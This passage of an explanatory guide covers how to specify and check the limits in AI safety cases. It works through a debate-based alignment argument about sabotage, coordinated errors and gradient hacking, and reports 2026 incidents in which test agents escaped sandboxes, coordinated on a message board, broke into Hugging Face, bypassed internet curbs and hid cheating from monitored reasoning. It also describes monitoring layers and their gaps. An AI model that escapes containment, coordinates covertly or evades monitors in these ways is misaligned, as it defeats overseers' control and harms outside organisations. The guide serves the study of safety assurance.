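9. Attackers: the safeguards are meant to withstand one approved engineer who acts alone and spends up to six weeks trying to misuse the agent, and an outsider who can place text in bug reports but has no account. The safety case does not cover stronger attackers.
10. Planned changes: before changing any of these conditions, the company stops all copies of the agent. It restarts them only after it has revised and approved the safety case.
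11. Unplanned changes: if a condition fails, the company stops the affected tasks at once. If it cannot show within 30 minutes that the failure is limited to those tasks, it stops all copies.
12. After an unplanned stop: nobody merges work that the affected tasks produced after the company last confirmed that the condition held. The owner of the safety case, who may not be one of the agent's users, decides in writing whether the agent may restart.

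## See what a vague limit does to the argument

The coding agent's conditions are exact enough to check, but most published safety arguments contain much looser limits. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) is a good test case because its argument ends in a count of errors, so a reader can put in numbers and see how far the conclusion depends on a single vague word.

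### How the debate-based safety case works

The sketch concerns an AI agent that does research for the company that built it. The agent might sabotage that research, for instance by faking data, and the company might rely on the results when it builds its next model. An inability argument wouldn't work, because the agent is slightly better than people at many tasks. Buhl and colleagues instead try to show that the agent won't take actions that could lead to egregious harm, even though it is able to.

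The agent runs in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question that would take a person one or two weeks, not counting the computing time for experiments. It works for a fixed period, for example 12 hours, and returns something like a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre. A second copy, called the oracle, answers developers' questions but can't run code. The oracle needs its own safety case, and the developers have to show that using the two copies together adds no risk.

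The company trains the system through debates between two models. The prover breaks an answer down into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each one a probability. The debate follows one of these into still smaller claims until it reaches one simple enough for a judge to decide. The judge is a model that imitates human judgement. Both debaters' rewards depend on the result, and the designers want honesty to be the best strategy for both. Following a single path takes far less work than checking every claim. Buhl and colleagues compare it to Go, where one game covers a tiny fraction of the possible moves but is still evidence of who plays better.

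The safety case has four key claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, in which neither could do much better by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training during deployment keeps the error rate from rising above a slightly higher level, ε.
4. At that error rate, the system can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

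The evidence for the first claim has a large gap because nobody yet knows how to rule out exploration hacking, where a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. The second claim requires judges without serious systematic biases. Experiments suggest that debate helps judges when the debaters have information the judges lack, but they haven't shown the same benefit when everyone has much the same information. To support the third claim, the company keeps holding debates about the agent's actions and retrains the agent on the results.

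The fourth claim depends most directly on the deployment specification. It holds only in a low-stakes context, meaning a deployment in which a small number of bad actions can't cause unacceptable harm. The argument uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ε′ | Highest error rate at the end of training |
| ε | Highest error rate during deployment |
| n | Number of actions the agent takes in a run |
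| Z | Smallest number of bad actions that could cause an unacceptable outcome |
| k | Number of decisions the system makes before the company retrains it |
| ρ | Worst loss that any single decision could cause |
| T | Total number of decisions, or time steps, in the deployment |

### Why the length of the deployment matters

Regret is the total value a system loses compared with a fully aligned one. If the company could train the system on a perfect objective, the regret would be at most on the order of ρk√T. This loss comes from new situations, which the system may handle badly until the company retrains it, so it grows with the delay k and with the damage ρ that each decision can do.

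Debate doesn't provide a perfect objective, so Buhl and colleagues give a fuller bound of O(ρk√T + ρε′T) in a footnote. The second term covers the mistakes that remain after training. Each decision has a chance of up to ε′ of being wrong and causing a loss of up to ρ, and retraining never removes that loss.

The O means the bound leaves out constant factors, so it describes how the loss grows but not its size in dollars. If the deployment becomes 100 times longer, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold. If we ignore the constants, the second term overtakes the first when √T equals k/ε′. With a delay of 10 decisions, that happens after 10 billion decisions at an error rate of 0.01%, but after only a million at 1%.

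A deployment could therefore be acceptable for a month but unacceptable over five years, even if the system, its error rate and its setting stayed the same. The sketch limits the length of each run but not the number of runs, so a specification based on it would need an end date or a cap on the total number of decisions.

### How large is the data centre?

During a run, the agent "can use datacentre resources arbitrarily", but Buhl and colleagues don't give the size of the data centre. The table compares two possible data centres, assuming each accelerator (a chip built for AI calculations) does 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. It uses the same conversions as for the coding agent, 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token and 100,000 tokens per action.

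| | 1,000 accelerators | 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP in 12 hours | 1.7 × 10^22 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| Tokens, if the agent uses all of it | 86 billion | 8.6 trillion |
| Actions | 860,000 | 86 million |

These are rough upper limits, since a research agent would spend much of the computation on experiments. But both data centres fit the wording, and six runs in the larger one would exceed the EU's training computation threshold for models with systemic risk.

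The difference affects more than one of the key claims. The company must check every action with a debate, so a hundred times as many actions need a hundred times as many debates. If the company can't keep up, retraining falls behind and the third claim weakens. The agent could also train other models during the run. The error rate ε describes only the agent, and those models may make mistakes far more often.

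It's also unclear what counts as an "action", which Buhl and colleagues list as an open question. A cap on actions doesn't limit much if the company counts a command that can start programs on every machine in the data centre as one action. The definition also has to be the same for ε, n and Z. A writer could make n look small by treating an hour's work as one action, but an hour's work is much more likely to contain a mistake than a single command, and fewer bad hours would be enough to do harm.

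### How many errors could one run contain?

The sketch doesn't give values for the error rate ε, the number of actions n or the harmful number of errors Z. For example, if ε = 10^-4 and Z = 10, one action in 10,000 is bad and ten bad actions are enough to sabotage a paper. One agent that issues a command every four seconds takes about 10^4 actions in 12 hours, and ten such agents take about 10^5. The average number of errors per run, nε, is then about 1 with one agent and about 10 with ten.

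If the errors are independent, their number approximately follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of ten or more errors is then about 10^-7 for one agent and 54% for ten agents. A tenfold increase in actions raises the risk by a factor of about five million.

But Buhl and colleagues can't assume that errors are independent, because they conservatively treat every error as if the system had chosen it to do the most damage. A system that plans its sabotage could save up its errors, making none in nine runs out of ten and ten in the other. Its average would still be one error per run, which the error rate allows.

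Markov's inequality gives a limit that holds however the system arranges its errors. For a quantity that can't be negative, the chance of reaching Z is at most its average divided by Z, which here is nε/Z.

| Actions per run | Average errors | Chance of ten or more, if independent | Highest possible chance, if coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^4 | 1 | About 10^-7 | 10% |
| 10^5 | 10 | 54% | 100%, so no guarantee |

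In the bottom row, the agents could make ten bad moves in every run and never exceed the permitted error rate.

Repeated runs widen the gap. Two runs a day for six months come to about 360. If each run has 10^4 actions and errors are independent, the chance that any run contains ten errors is about 0.004%. If errors are coordinated, a 10% limit per run guarantees nothing after ten runs. Resetting the data centre stops the agent from building on its earlier work, but the agent still gets a new chance with each run. Buhl and colleagues add that the agent might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because the same underlying system would reason the same way each time.

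"An error rate of 10^-4" can mean more than one thing. If it is a strict cap on every run, an agent that takes 10^4 actions can make at most one error, so sabotage that needs ten errors is impossible. Under other readings of the same number, the risk per run is one in ten million or up to one in ten. A developer can estimate an average error rate from tests, but it's hard to see how any finite set of tests could establish a strict cap.

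To guarantee a risk below one in a million per run against coordinated errors, with 10^4 actions, the developer would need an error rate of 10^-9, which is 100,000 times lower than the assumed rate. The developer could also try to raise Z, the number of errors needed. In the sketch, a "checker" version of the model debates the finished paper several times, and developers use the paper only if it passes every time. If this raised Z from 10 to 100, the limit on risk for 10^5 actions would fall from 100% to 10%.

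A compute limit alone wouldn't keep n low enough. The smaller data centre could support up to 860,000 actions, which would produce 86 errors on average. Ten or more errors would then be nearly certain, even if the errors were independent. The specification needs to limit the number of actions as well as the number of accelerators.

### How capable is "not extremely superhuman"?

Buhl and colleagues also assume the system is not "*extremely* superhuman". Elsewhere they describe it as "slightly superhuman". A system well ahead of the best human researchers might be more than slightly superhuman without being extremely superhuman.

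The assumption is one of five reasons given for thinking the deployment is low-stakes, along with the agent's limited contact with the outside world, the continued training, the choice of questions on which people should be less biased, and the regular resets. It is also the only reason given for dismissing gradient hacking.

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and the gradient gives the direction of each step. In gradient hacking, a model uses its knowledge of this process to manipulate it. For instance, it might choose its answers so that training leaves one of its goals unchanged. If the system could do this, training might never reach the equilibrium that the first key claim requires.

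Each use of the assumption concerns different abilities. The low-stakes claim requires that the agent not be too good at hacking, persuasion or hiding errors in a paper. The argument against gradient hacking requires that it not understand its own training too well. An agent could be poor at breaking out of computers but exceptional at the theory of machine learning, which is what the company wants from an AI researcher. One of Buhl and colleagues' sample tasks involves gradient routing, a method of controlling which parts of a network each training step changes. Doing this to another model by editing its training code is much easier than an agent doing it to itself through its own answers, but both require some of the same knowledge.

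A specification could therefore state two limits. For the low-stakes claim, testers could ask the agent to get a false result past the checker, and set the highest success rate they will accept. For gradient hacking, they could tell the model to keep a harmless habit while they train it to drop that habit. If the habit lasts longer than it does in a copy that wasn't told to keep it, the model may have some ability to resist training. A model could hide this ability, so passing this test would be weaker evidence than failing it.

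The limit also has to apply throughout the deployment, because the agent keeps learning. Buhl and colleagues recognise that it might discover more harmful actions and need fewer of them. Suppose Z falls from ten to five while the agent still takes 10^4 actions per run. The chance of enough independent errors then rises from about 10^-7 to 0.4%. Someone who checked only the compute, the number of actions and the error rate would miss this increase, because all three would be unchanged.

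### What can go wrong

These two phrases cause trouble in different ways, and other safety cases contain similar examples.

A vague limit can make it impossible to say whether a claim is true. In their 2026 study of a fictional robotics company, Barrett and colleagues list 18 defeaters, including one against DeepMind's claim that its model lacks "basic situational awareness". The term is too imprecise to establish what would satisfy or defeat the claim, so a developer could design or interpret its tests to reach the conclusion it wants. They rate this as a moderate problem because a better definition would fix it. "Severe harm" may be harder to fix. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, DeepMind has defined it elsewhere as harm to humanity on a significant scale, and has said that society should decide which incidents qualify. Perhaps it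 should, but until it does, reviewers can't use that decision to check a claim.

A vague limit can also let a claim extend beyond its evidence. A developer might measure the agent's error rate with 1,000 accelerators and later move the agent to a data centre with 100,000. The move wouldn't break any stated limit, so the old measurement would stay in the safety case as if it still applied. The word "arbitrarily" is dangerous because it covers settings that nobody has tested, even though its meaning is clear enough.

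A breach can go unnoticed when nobody has described what one would look like. DeepMind sets an alert threshold below each capability level it considers critical. In the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepMind assumes that if a model stays below the alert threshold, no model developed before the next regular test will reach the critical level. *Lessons from External Review* points out that situational awareness makes AI products more useful, so developers are working to increase it. The paper says the safety case should explain what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Without that explanation, staff might see the model show situational awareness many times before the next test and not realise that it mattered.

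Finally, a term can change its meaning from one claim to the next. "Not extremely superhuman" does this, and so does "latency" in the debate sketch. Buhl and colleagues define k as the latency before retraining, which should be short, but in support of the third key claim they write that the latency, "i.e. frequency of updates", should be "high enough". An engineer who followed that instruction using the original definition would retrain the system less often, the opposite of what Buhl and colleagues intend. They also use n for both the number of actions and the number of debates about the finished paper. These slips are harmless in a research paper, but either could produce a wrong setting in a deployment specification.

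### Is it fair to ask a sketch for numbers?

Buhl and colleagues could reasonably object to much of this. They call the details of their sketch hypothetical, say the argument "is not strong with current techniques", and list the research that could improve it. They also say a real safety case should preferably state its claims in terms of probabilities. They wanted to find out which evidence is missing, and numbers for an imaginary data centre wouldn't have helped much with that. The danger is that a developer will copy the phrases into a real specification.

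Anthropic took a similar approach in 2024, when it published three sketches of safety cases for models that might be capable of sabotage. The post's author wrote that a safety case should ideally bound the probability of catastrophe, but gave no bounds and no target level of risk. The author explained that the target would depend on information that wasn't yet available, and that future research could justify very different levels of confidence. The author, who wasn't necessarily speaking for the company, thought none of the three sketches fully succeeded.

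In one of them, the hypothetical developer monitors the model's internal activity for patterns linked to deception or harmful plans, and withdraws the model if the most worrying patterns appear "more than a handful of times" in deployment. If the monitor gave a false alarm in one session in a million, a developer with 10 million sessions a day would see about ten false alarms on the first day and might have to withdraw a harmless model. With 1,000 sessions a day, it would expect one false alarm in nearly three years, so even two or three alarms would be a serious warning. A real version would have to state the limit as a rate, or as a count for a stated number of sessions.

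Adding a number too early can create a different problem, because a reader could easily mistake "one in 10,000" for the result of an analysis, which wouldn't happen with "very low". Barrett and colleagues' robotics company replaced DeepMind's undefined "severe harm" with a numerical threshold and set a risk target of one in 10,000. But nobody derived that target or assessed how confident the company could be of meeting it, and Barrett and colleagues list this among their unresolved defeaters.

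The 10^-7 in the error calculation is just as easy to misread, because it holds only if the errors are independent. If there is a 1% chance that they are coordinated, and coordination allows a 10% chance of sabotage, this adds a risk of 0.1%, about 10,000 times the calculated figure. Anyone who quotes 10^-7 should give the probability that the errors are not independent, or at least say that they can't estimate it.

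### How confident can a developer be?

A claim may contain a probability, and the developer's confidence in the claim is a separate probability. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sunshine. If such forecasts are right 19 times in 20, people can be 95% confident in them, and that figure describes the forecasting method more than tomorrow's weather.

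One attempt to calculate confidence covered a small part of the cyber template. The claim in that part is that a developer can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days, with one day to detect the attack, five to revise the safety case and one to withdraw the model. The claim depends on seven components: evidence for each of the three steps, the provenance of each piece of evidence, and the assumption that the three steps are enough.

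For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave these seven components probabilities between 60% and 90%, which multiply to about 17%. A more cautious method adds up the doubts (one minus each probability) and subtracts the total from one. Here the doubts total more than one, so the confidence is zero. For 95% confidence in the whole claim, which is only one part of a much larger safety case, both methods require about 99.3% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues think this would be extremely difficult to reach.

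"Seven days" is about as exact as a limit can be. The low figures come from doubts about whether the developer can meet that limit, and rewording it wouldn't remove those doubts. Barrett and colleagues note that a developer can make a weaker claim to be more confident in it. The developer could more easily promise to take the model offline within ten days than within seven, but the attacker would have three more days to use it.

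Multiplication also assumes that the components are independent, although the same team and budget may support all of them. The cautious method doesn't need this assumption, contrary to what Barrett and colleagues say. It adds up the doubts, which gives a valid minimum however they are related, much as Markov's inequality does for errors. Under both methods, a developer who makes a hidden assumption explicit adds another component, which lowers the calculated confidence even though the safety case has improved. Barrett and colleagues advise caution with absolute figures and expect producing them to be more useful than the figures themselves, because it leads people to examine each doubt in turn.

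Another proposed category, contextual doubt, covers uncertainty about outside conditions that the developer can't control. Vague operating conditions add to this doubt without anyone having to record it. If the specification doesn't state the size of the data centre, nobody has to estimate the chance that the developer will enlarge it.

### When is a qualitative limit acceptable?

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that both traditional safety engineers and AI safety researchers accept qualitative arguments, and expects many quantitative methods to struggle with systems as unpredictable as frontier AI. British regulation, for example, relies heavily on the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". The person responsible keeps reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit, then decides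 whether to accept the remaining risk. The principle contains no number, but industry standards help people apply it to a nuclear plant or a car, and frontier AI developers have few comparable standards.

Feakins and colleagues are more critical. They argue that AI researchers who build safety cases concentrate on showing that a finished model is safe to deploy, whereas engineers in other fields manage risk from the first design decisions until the system is retired. An aircraft, for example, is safe because of choices its makers made throughout development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. They also object that the cyber template rests its claim that a system poses no risk of novel attacks directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two.

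The first criticism applies less to the debate sketch than to most others, because the sketch's main evidence concerns how the company trains the system. But the criticism helps explain why limits end up vague. If a developer starts the safety case after building the model and the data centre, it will be tempted to word the limits to cover what it already has. If it decides at the start how many actions its argument can tolerate, it can build the data centre to enforce that limit. Without the missing arguments, a reader also can't tell which limits the evidence depends on.

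A limit can be exact without a number. Engineers can check "no external connection" and "reset after every run", and will mostly agree on the answer. "An error rate of 10^-4" has a number but is unclear until someone defines what counts as an action and says whether the rate is an average.

Some vagueness is harmless. To check, the writer can find the most dangerous system that fits the wording and see whether the argument still holds for it. The calculation above suggests that the debate-based argument would work less well with 100,000 accelerators than with 1,000, so leaving the size of the data centre open up to that point would probably weaken the argument.

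For some abilities, including gradient hacking, there may not yet be a test good enough to support a numerical limit. A qualitative limit can still be acceptable if the specification names the person who decides whether the system is within it, lists the observations that would suggest it is not, and requires the deployment to stop when that person is unsure. OpenAI came close to this when it restricted work on Astra before it was sure of the model's level. The person who decides should not have a project that depends on the answer.

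For the research agent, "offline" and "reset" can stay roughly as they are, with a list of what the reset erases. The two loose phrases could become:

1. The data centre contains no more than 1,000 accelerators, each capable of no more than 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second.
2. The agent may take no more than 10,000 actions in a run. Every command counts as an action, including commands from any program or model that the agent has started.
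3. The company will carry out no more than 100 runs under this safety case.
4. The company stops using the agent if it gets a false result past the checker more often than the safety case allows, or if it shows any ability to resist training. A named reviewer outside the research team decides any unclear case.

If the error rate is 10^-4 and it takes ten errors to cause harm, these limits still guarantee only that the chance of coordinated sabotage is at most 10% in each run, and they guarantee nothing over 100 runs. The developer would have to reduce the error rate, make sabotage require more errors, or find evidence that the agent can't coordinate its errors.

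## Check that the stated limits hold

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic found that their models had reached the internet from test environments that should have had no connection to it. OpenAI later found the same problem in a training run that had a safety case. Each time, the limit was clear, but the company wrongly believed that it held.

The table shows how the coding agent's company could check its own limits.

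| Limit | Check | Who and when | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Compare a digital fingerprint of the deployed weights with that of the tested version | Infrastructure staff, whenever the model server starts | Changes to prompts, tools or scaffolding |
| Tokens, tasks and copies | Count them at the model server | Software during every task; finance staff compare the totals with the bill each month | Use through another account or server |
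| Capability | Repeat the tests at 40 million tokens per problem | Testers from outside the team that uses the agent, every month | Abilities the testers fail to draw out |
| Network access and permissions | Compare the actual settings with the specification, then attack them | Security staff, daily for settings and before launch for attacks | Flaws nobody has found yet |
| Human review | Record reading times and plant harmless flaws in the code | The owner of the safety case, every week | Real flaws that are harder to spot than the planted ones |

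All of these checks need records that neither the agent nor its users can edit.

### Compute: estimates, meters and quotas

Developers usually estimate training compute in two ways. They can count the operations the training required, at about six per active parameter for each token of training text, or they can multiply the number of chips by the useful operations each chip performed per second and the number of seconds they ran. The two estimates should roughly agree.

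Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The first method gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 26 days on 10,000 accelerators that each do 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. If the cluster was used for 40 days according to its records, the second method gives about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the European threshold. The extra two weeks might be due to failed runs or to reinforcement learning that the first estimate left out.

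Both methods rely on the developer's own records. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way for outsiders to check those records. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights during training, and inspectors would test whether the snapshots matched the developer's account of the run. Inspectors would also have to track who owns the chips, because a developer could train on machines it hadn't declared. This would help verify training compute, but not how long a finished model works on each task.

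For inference, the model server is the best place to count tokens, since every token passes through it. A quota can then stop a task automatically, but only once the meter updates. At the earlier rate of 2.2 million tokens an hour, a task could run about 180,000 tokens over its limit if the meter updates every five minutes. The company could set the automatic stop at 19.8 million tokens to keep every task under 20 million.

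A meter can measure each task's compute accurately and still miss the total used on one problem. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July the company's agents pooled their work and computing power across runs that should have been separate. Each run could have stayed within its own limit while the group used far more compute on a shared goal. The coding agent's specification counts linked tasks as one, but this rule only helps if the company can detect the link.

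### Capability: repeat the tests

Running the coding agent on all 160 test problems uses up to 6.4 billion tokens, or 40 million per problem. That costs about $5,400 at the Claude Opus price used earlier, so the company can afford to repeat the tests every month and after any change in how engineers prompt the agent.

Frequent testing will produce false alarms. The agent scored 18% on the easier set, and the company must stop using it if it scores above 22%. If the testers draw 100 new problems each month and the agent's true ability stays at 18%, it has about a one-in-eight chance of exceeding the limit each time. Over six months, at least one false alarm is more likely than not. A manager may be tempted to repeat a failed test until the agent passes, which would defeat the test's purpose. The company should decide in advance how many problems a retest will use, and combine the results of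 both tests instead of choosing the lower score.

Outside evaluators can try methods the company hasn't thought of, and they have less reason to hope for a low score. But even a good test before deployment covers only part of what a model will do in use. IT Brief reports that a limited internal rollout at OpenAI revealed behaviour that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI explains that previous models usually stopped when they met a restriction, whereas the new one often kept trying. The company withdrew access, wrote new tests based on the failures and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before restoring restricted access. A small, closely watched rollout is therefore a useful test, as long as the company can stop it quickly.

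### Conditions: inspect the settings, then attack them

A configuration audit compares the system's actual settings with the specification. Software can run this audit daily on the coding agent's firewall rules, permissions and user list. It should also run the audit after each change, because OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) warns that several seemingly unrelated changes can combine over days or weeks to open a gap.

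An audit also needs a rule to compare the settings with. AISI ran a cyber test in which agents had open internet access but no explicit instructions on how they could use it. An audit would have found the internet connection as intended, yet OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol took two unsanctioned actions, and that AISI considers the missing instructions a possible cause.

An audit can't find a flaw that nobody knows about, so the company also needs people or other AI agents to try to break out. OpenAI's data from July suggest three ways to make such a test harder:

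- Give the agent a large budget. The longer OpenAI's models could work, the more likely they were to probe their sandbox.
- Include impossible tasks. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 problems in ExploitGym, the hacking test in use at the time. Those problems made up 93% of the ones that agents discussed on their unauthorised message board.
- Remove the helpful instructions. With the system prompt and software that OpenAI uses in its products, models became over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in a later test.

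A company that tests isolation with short, easy tasks and a careful system prompt could get a perfect result but learn very little about whether the isolation holds. The coding agent's testers should give it a bug that can't be fixed and let it use all 20 million tokens.

The number of test runs also matters. If the agent never escapes in 1,000 runs, its true escape rate could be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, it would escape about 30 times in the 10,000 tasks the specification allows. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) say better security controls alone won't prevent more incidents like July's. The company therefore also has to watch the agent while it works.

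### Safety performance indicators

Live monitoring can produce thousands of measurements, most of them irrelevant to the safety case. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, uses safety performance indicators to identify the relevant ones. Each indicator combines a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false, even if nobody has been hurt.

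For example, a carmaker might claim that its car keeps a safe distance from pedestrians. An indicator for that claim could be the number of times per million kilometres that the car passes within a metre of a pedestrian. Average journey time is an ordinary performance measure, because a slow journey doesn't cast doubt on any safety claim.

The coding agent's company could use these indicators:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold |
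|---|---|---|
| The agent can't reach outside addresses | Connections to any address not on the approved list | One |
| Separate tasks don't share work | Messages or files that pass between tasks, except merged code | One |
| Reviewers catch 95% of planted flaws | Misses among the last 30 planted flaws | Five |
| Monitoring covers every task | Tasks in the server's log with no monitoring record | One |

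The third threshold allows for bad luck. If reviewers catch 95% of the flaws, as claimed, they will miss an average of 1.5 in 30. The chance that they miss five or more is under 2%, so five misses are good evidence that the claim is wrong.

A count of zero can also mean that the detector is broken. To test it, the company could make one forbidden connection each week from a machine that holds nothing valuable and confirm that the alarm goes off.

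### July: the attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, including one it had no plans to release. Many of the test environments did not permit internet access, and the agents were supposed to work separately. The agents got around both restrictions and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack on 11–13 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) highlights the alert of 27 June, and OpenAI's two accounts of the incident add the rest:

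| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet | The leaders who handled the July alert didn't grasp the significance of the board |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop |
| 5 July | Another alert followed an outage in a shared service | OpenAI took the service offline, then resumed testing on 7 July |
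| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had attacked it | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether the attack affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Staff found credentials that matched the ones taken from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face, and announced its involvement the next day |

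The agents had regained internet access on 8 July, 11 days before the alert that stopped the tests. An agent had first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, 54 days before the alert. Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI took even longer to stop all work with that family of models. It reported on 23 July that it had done so, but then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It also removed the hacking test, rebuilt the affected systems and locked away the model's weights.

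More alerts might not have helped on 27 June, because staff had already traced the activity to the test and seen that agents were using a message board. They lacked a rule requiring them to stop the test after any such communication. An indicator with a threshold of one would have given them that rule. The on-call staff would then have needed approval to continue, instead of deciding for themselves whether the problem was serious enough to interrupt a test.

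OpenAI's monitoring of its models' step-by-step reasoning also did not cover these tests. The company already had AI systems that read this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour in many training runs and most internal coding work.

### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during cyber tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model. Anthropic had removed the models' usual cyber safeguards for the tests. In one case, a configuration error gave internet access to an outside company's test environment that should have been closed, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

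The earliest case was at least about three months old when Anthropic disclosed it. Anthropic may have noticed the problem well before then, so the case's age at disclosure is only an upper limit on the time to detection.

A configuration audit is a good way to catch this kind of mistake. A script that tried to open an outside web page before each test could have revealed the connection in seconds. But another company ran that environment, so Anthropic would have needed the right to inspect it or a requirement that the company run the script and send proof. A specification that covers only the developer's own machines would leave out a condition the test depends on.

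Anthropic halted external cyber tests and paused some higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Nolan (2026) compared Anthropic's response with OpenAI's in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. Axios reports that Anthropic had resumed most of the work under new safeguards by 1 September.

### 20 September: a safety case with a false assumption

OpenAI's safety case for the training run that went wrong in September assumed that the model could not reach the live internet, and that monitoring would detect it if it did. The quoted passage in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) lets readers compare these assumptions with what happened.

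The agent had to identify something about a person who wrote a blog post, using only a stored copy of the web. Its searches failed, and it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. After a test question about the capital of France worked, it sent 18 more.

The first assumption was therefore false, but the second held. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to The Tribune. The run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't, and staff became confused about whether it should have. Someone stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. That was about five times the 30 minutes OpenAI's August rule allows for ruling out a false alarm.

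The argument depended on a third claim, that OpenAI would stop the run promptly after detecting a breach. Without a prompt shutdown, even good monitoring only records what the agent does. OpenAI could have tested this claim before training began by triggering a false alert and timing the shutdown.

OpenAI abandoned training that model and paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed the paused work on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. OpenAI stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause later, so some of the other work may have stopped for less than 11 days.

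During OpenAI's 11-day pause in training frontier models, teams of AI agents attacked its research environments. They found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape, communicate and reach the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, OpenAI fixed these problems and concluded that it had found no route to the internet that agents "could trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. Agents might still find a route that is harder to exploit.

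### How quickly can OpenAI notice and stop a breach?

OpenAI described its expanded monitoring on 29 October. As NDTV Profit explains, it has up to four layers:

1. Simple detectors look for worrying patterns in the model's internal activity. A random 5% of the activity they pass also goes to the next layer.
2. An AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversations, reasoning and tool use.
3. An investigating agent looks at the wider context, such as the purpose of the test.
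4. For sensitive work, another investigation compares the agent's transcript with network logs and other outside evidence, then decides whether to alert a person.

Frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, skip the first layer and go straight to the AI reviewer.

The 5% sample is much better at catching long campaigns than single acts. If the detectors miss everything and OpenAI samples each piece of activity independently, one bad act has a 5% chance of reaching the reviewer. With 45 bad acts, the chance that at least one reaches the reviewer is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%, though the reviewer still has to recognise it as bad.

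In August, OpenAI said that it aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting worrying behaviour, which may have begun some time earlier. OpenAI is now moving towards reviews at least every 30 minutes for frontier reinforcement learning and Codex. With those reviews, a breach could last 90 minutes without anyone missing a target, allowing 30 minutes for a review to detect it, 30 to issue the alert and 30 for staff to rule out a false alarm. In that time, 50 copies of the coding agent would use about 165 million tokens. The usual delay should be shorter, because high-priority alerts now typically reach staff within 15 minutes and some critical alerts pause the work automatically.

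The improved stop control reportedly takes 35 seconds. For a safety case, the company would have to state when that period starts and whether it ends with the command or with the last copy shutting down. A fast control wouldn't have prevented the whole delay in September, when staff were unsure whether the run should stop.

OpenAI also replayed the July incident through its new system. The alert came about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used its investigation to improve its monitors' ability to detect exactly this kind of behaviour, so the replay was probably not an independent test. It is also unclear when the 30 minutes began, because OpenAI's technical report dates the agents' first internet access to 8 July, three days before the break-in. The 15-minute detection in September is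 better evidence because it came from a live run with a different kind of breach, but it is only one case.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% overhead, though this varies widely between types of work. A similar overhead on the coding agent's 200 billion tokens would cost about $34,000 at the Opus price. That seems cheap compared with employing the ten engineers the company needs for code review.

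The system monitors all internal Codex use, every reinforcement learning run and evaluation with models at least as capable as Astra, and "most" workloads with models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. External monitoring is more limited and doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff, so customers who rely on it may need to set up alerts for their own security teams.

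OpenAI has also seen agents continue to cheat while keeping the cheating out of their written reasoning. To avoid encouraging this, it doesn't change an agent's reward when a monitor flags its behaviour. But training may then reinforce any cheating that earned a reward.

### What outsiders have confirmed

These speed and cost figures come from OpenAI, and the most detailed outside investigation didn't check them. That investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), examined how the agents behaved in July. Wijk and Cotra work at METR and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations. The three spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of more than 70,000 messages and files.

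They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the main message board and about 700 had joined the attack. This confirms that the condition that agents work separately had failed on a large scale. Their work didn't cover OpenAI's detection, response or planned fixes, and they hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication.

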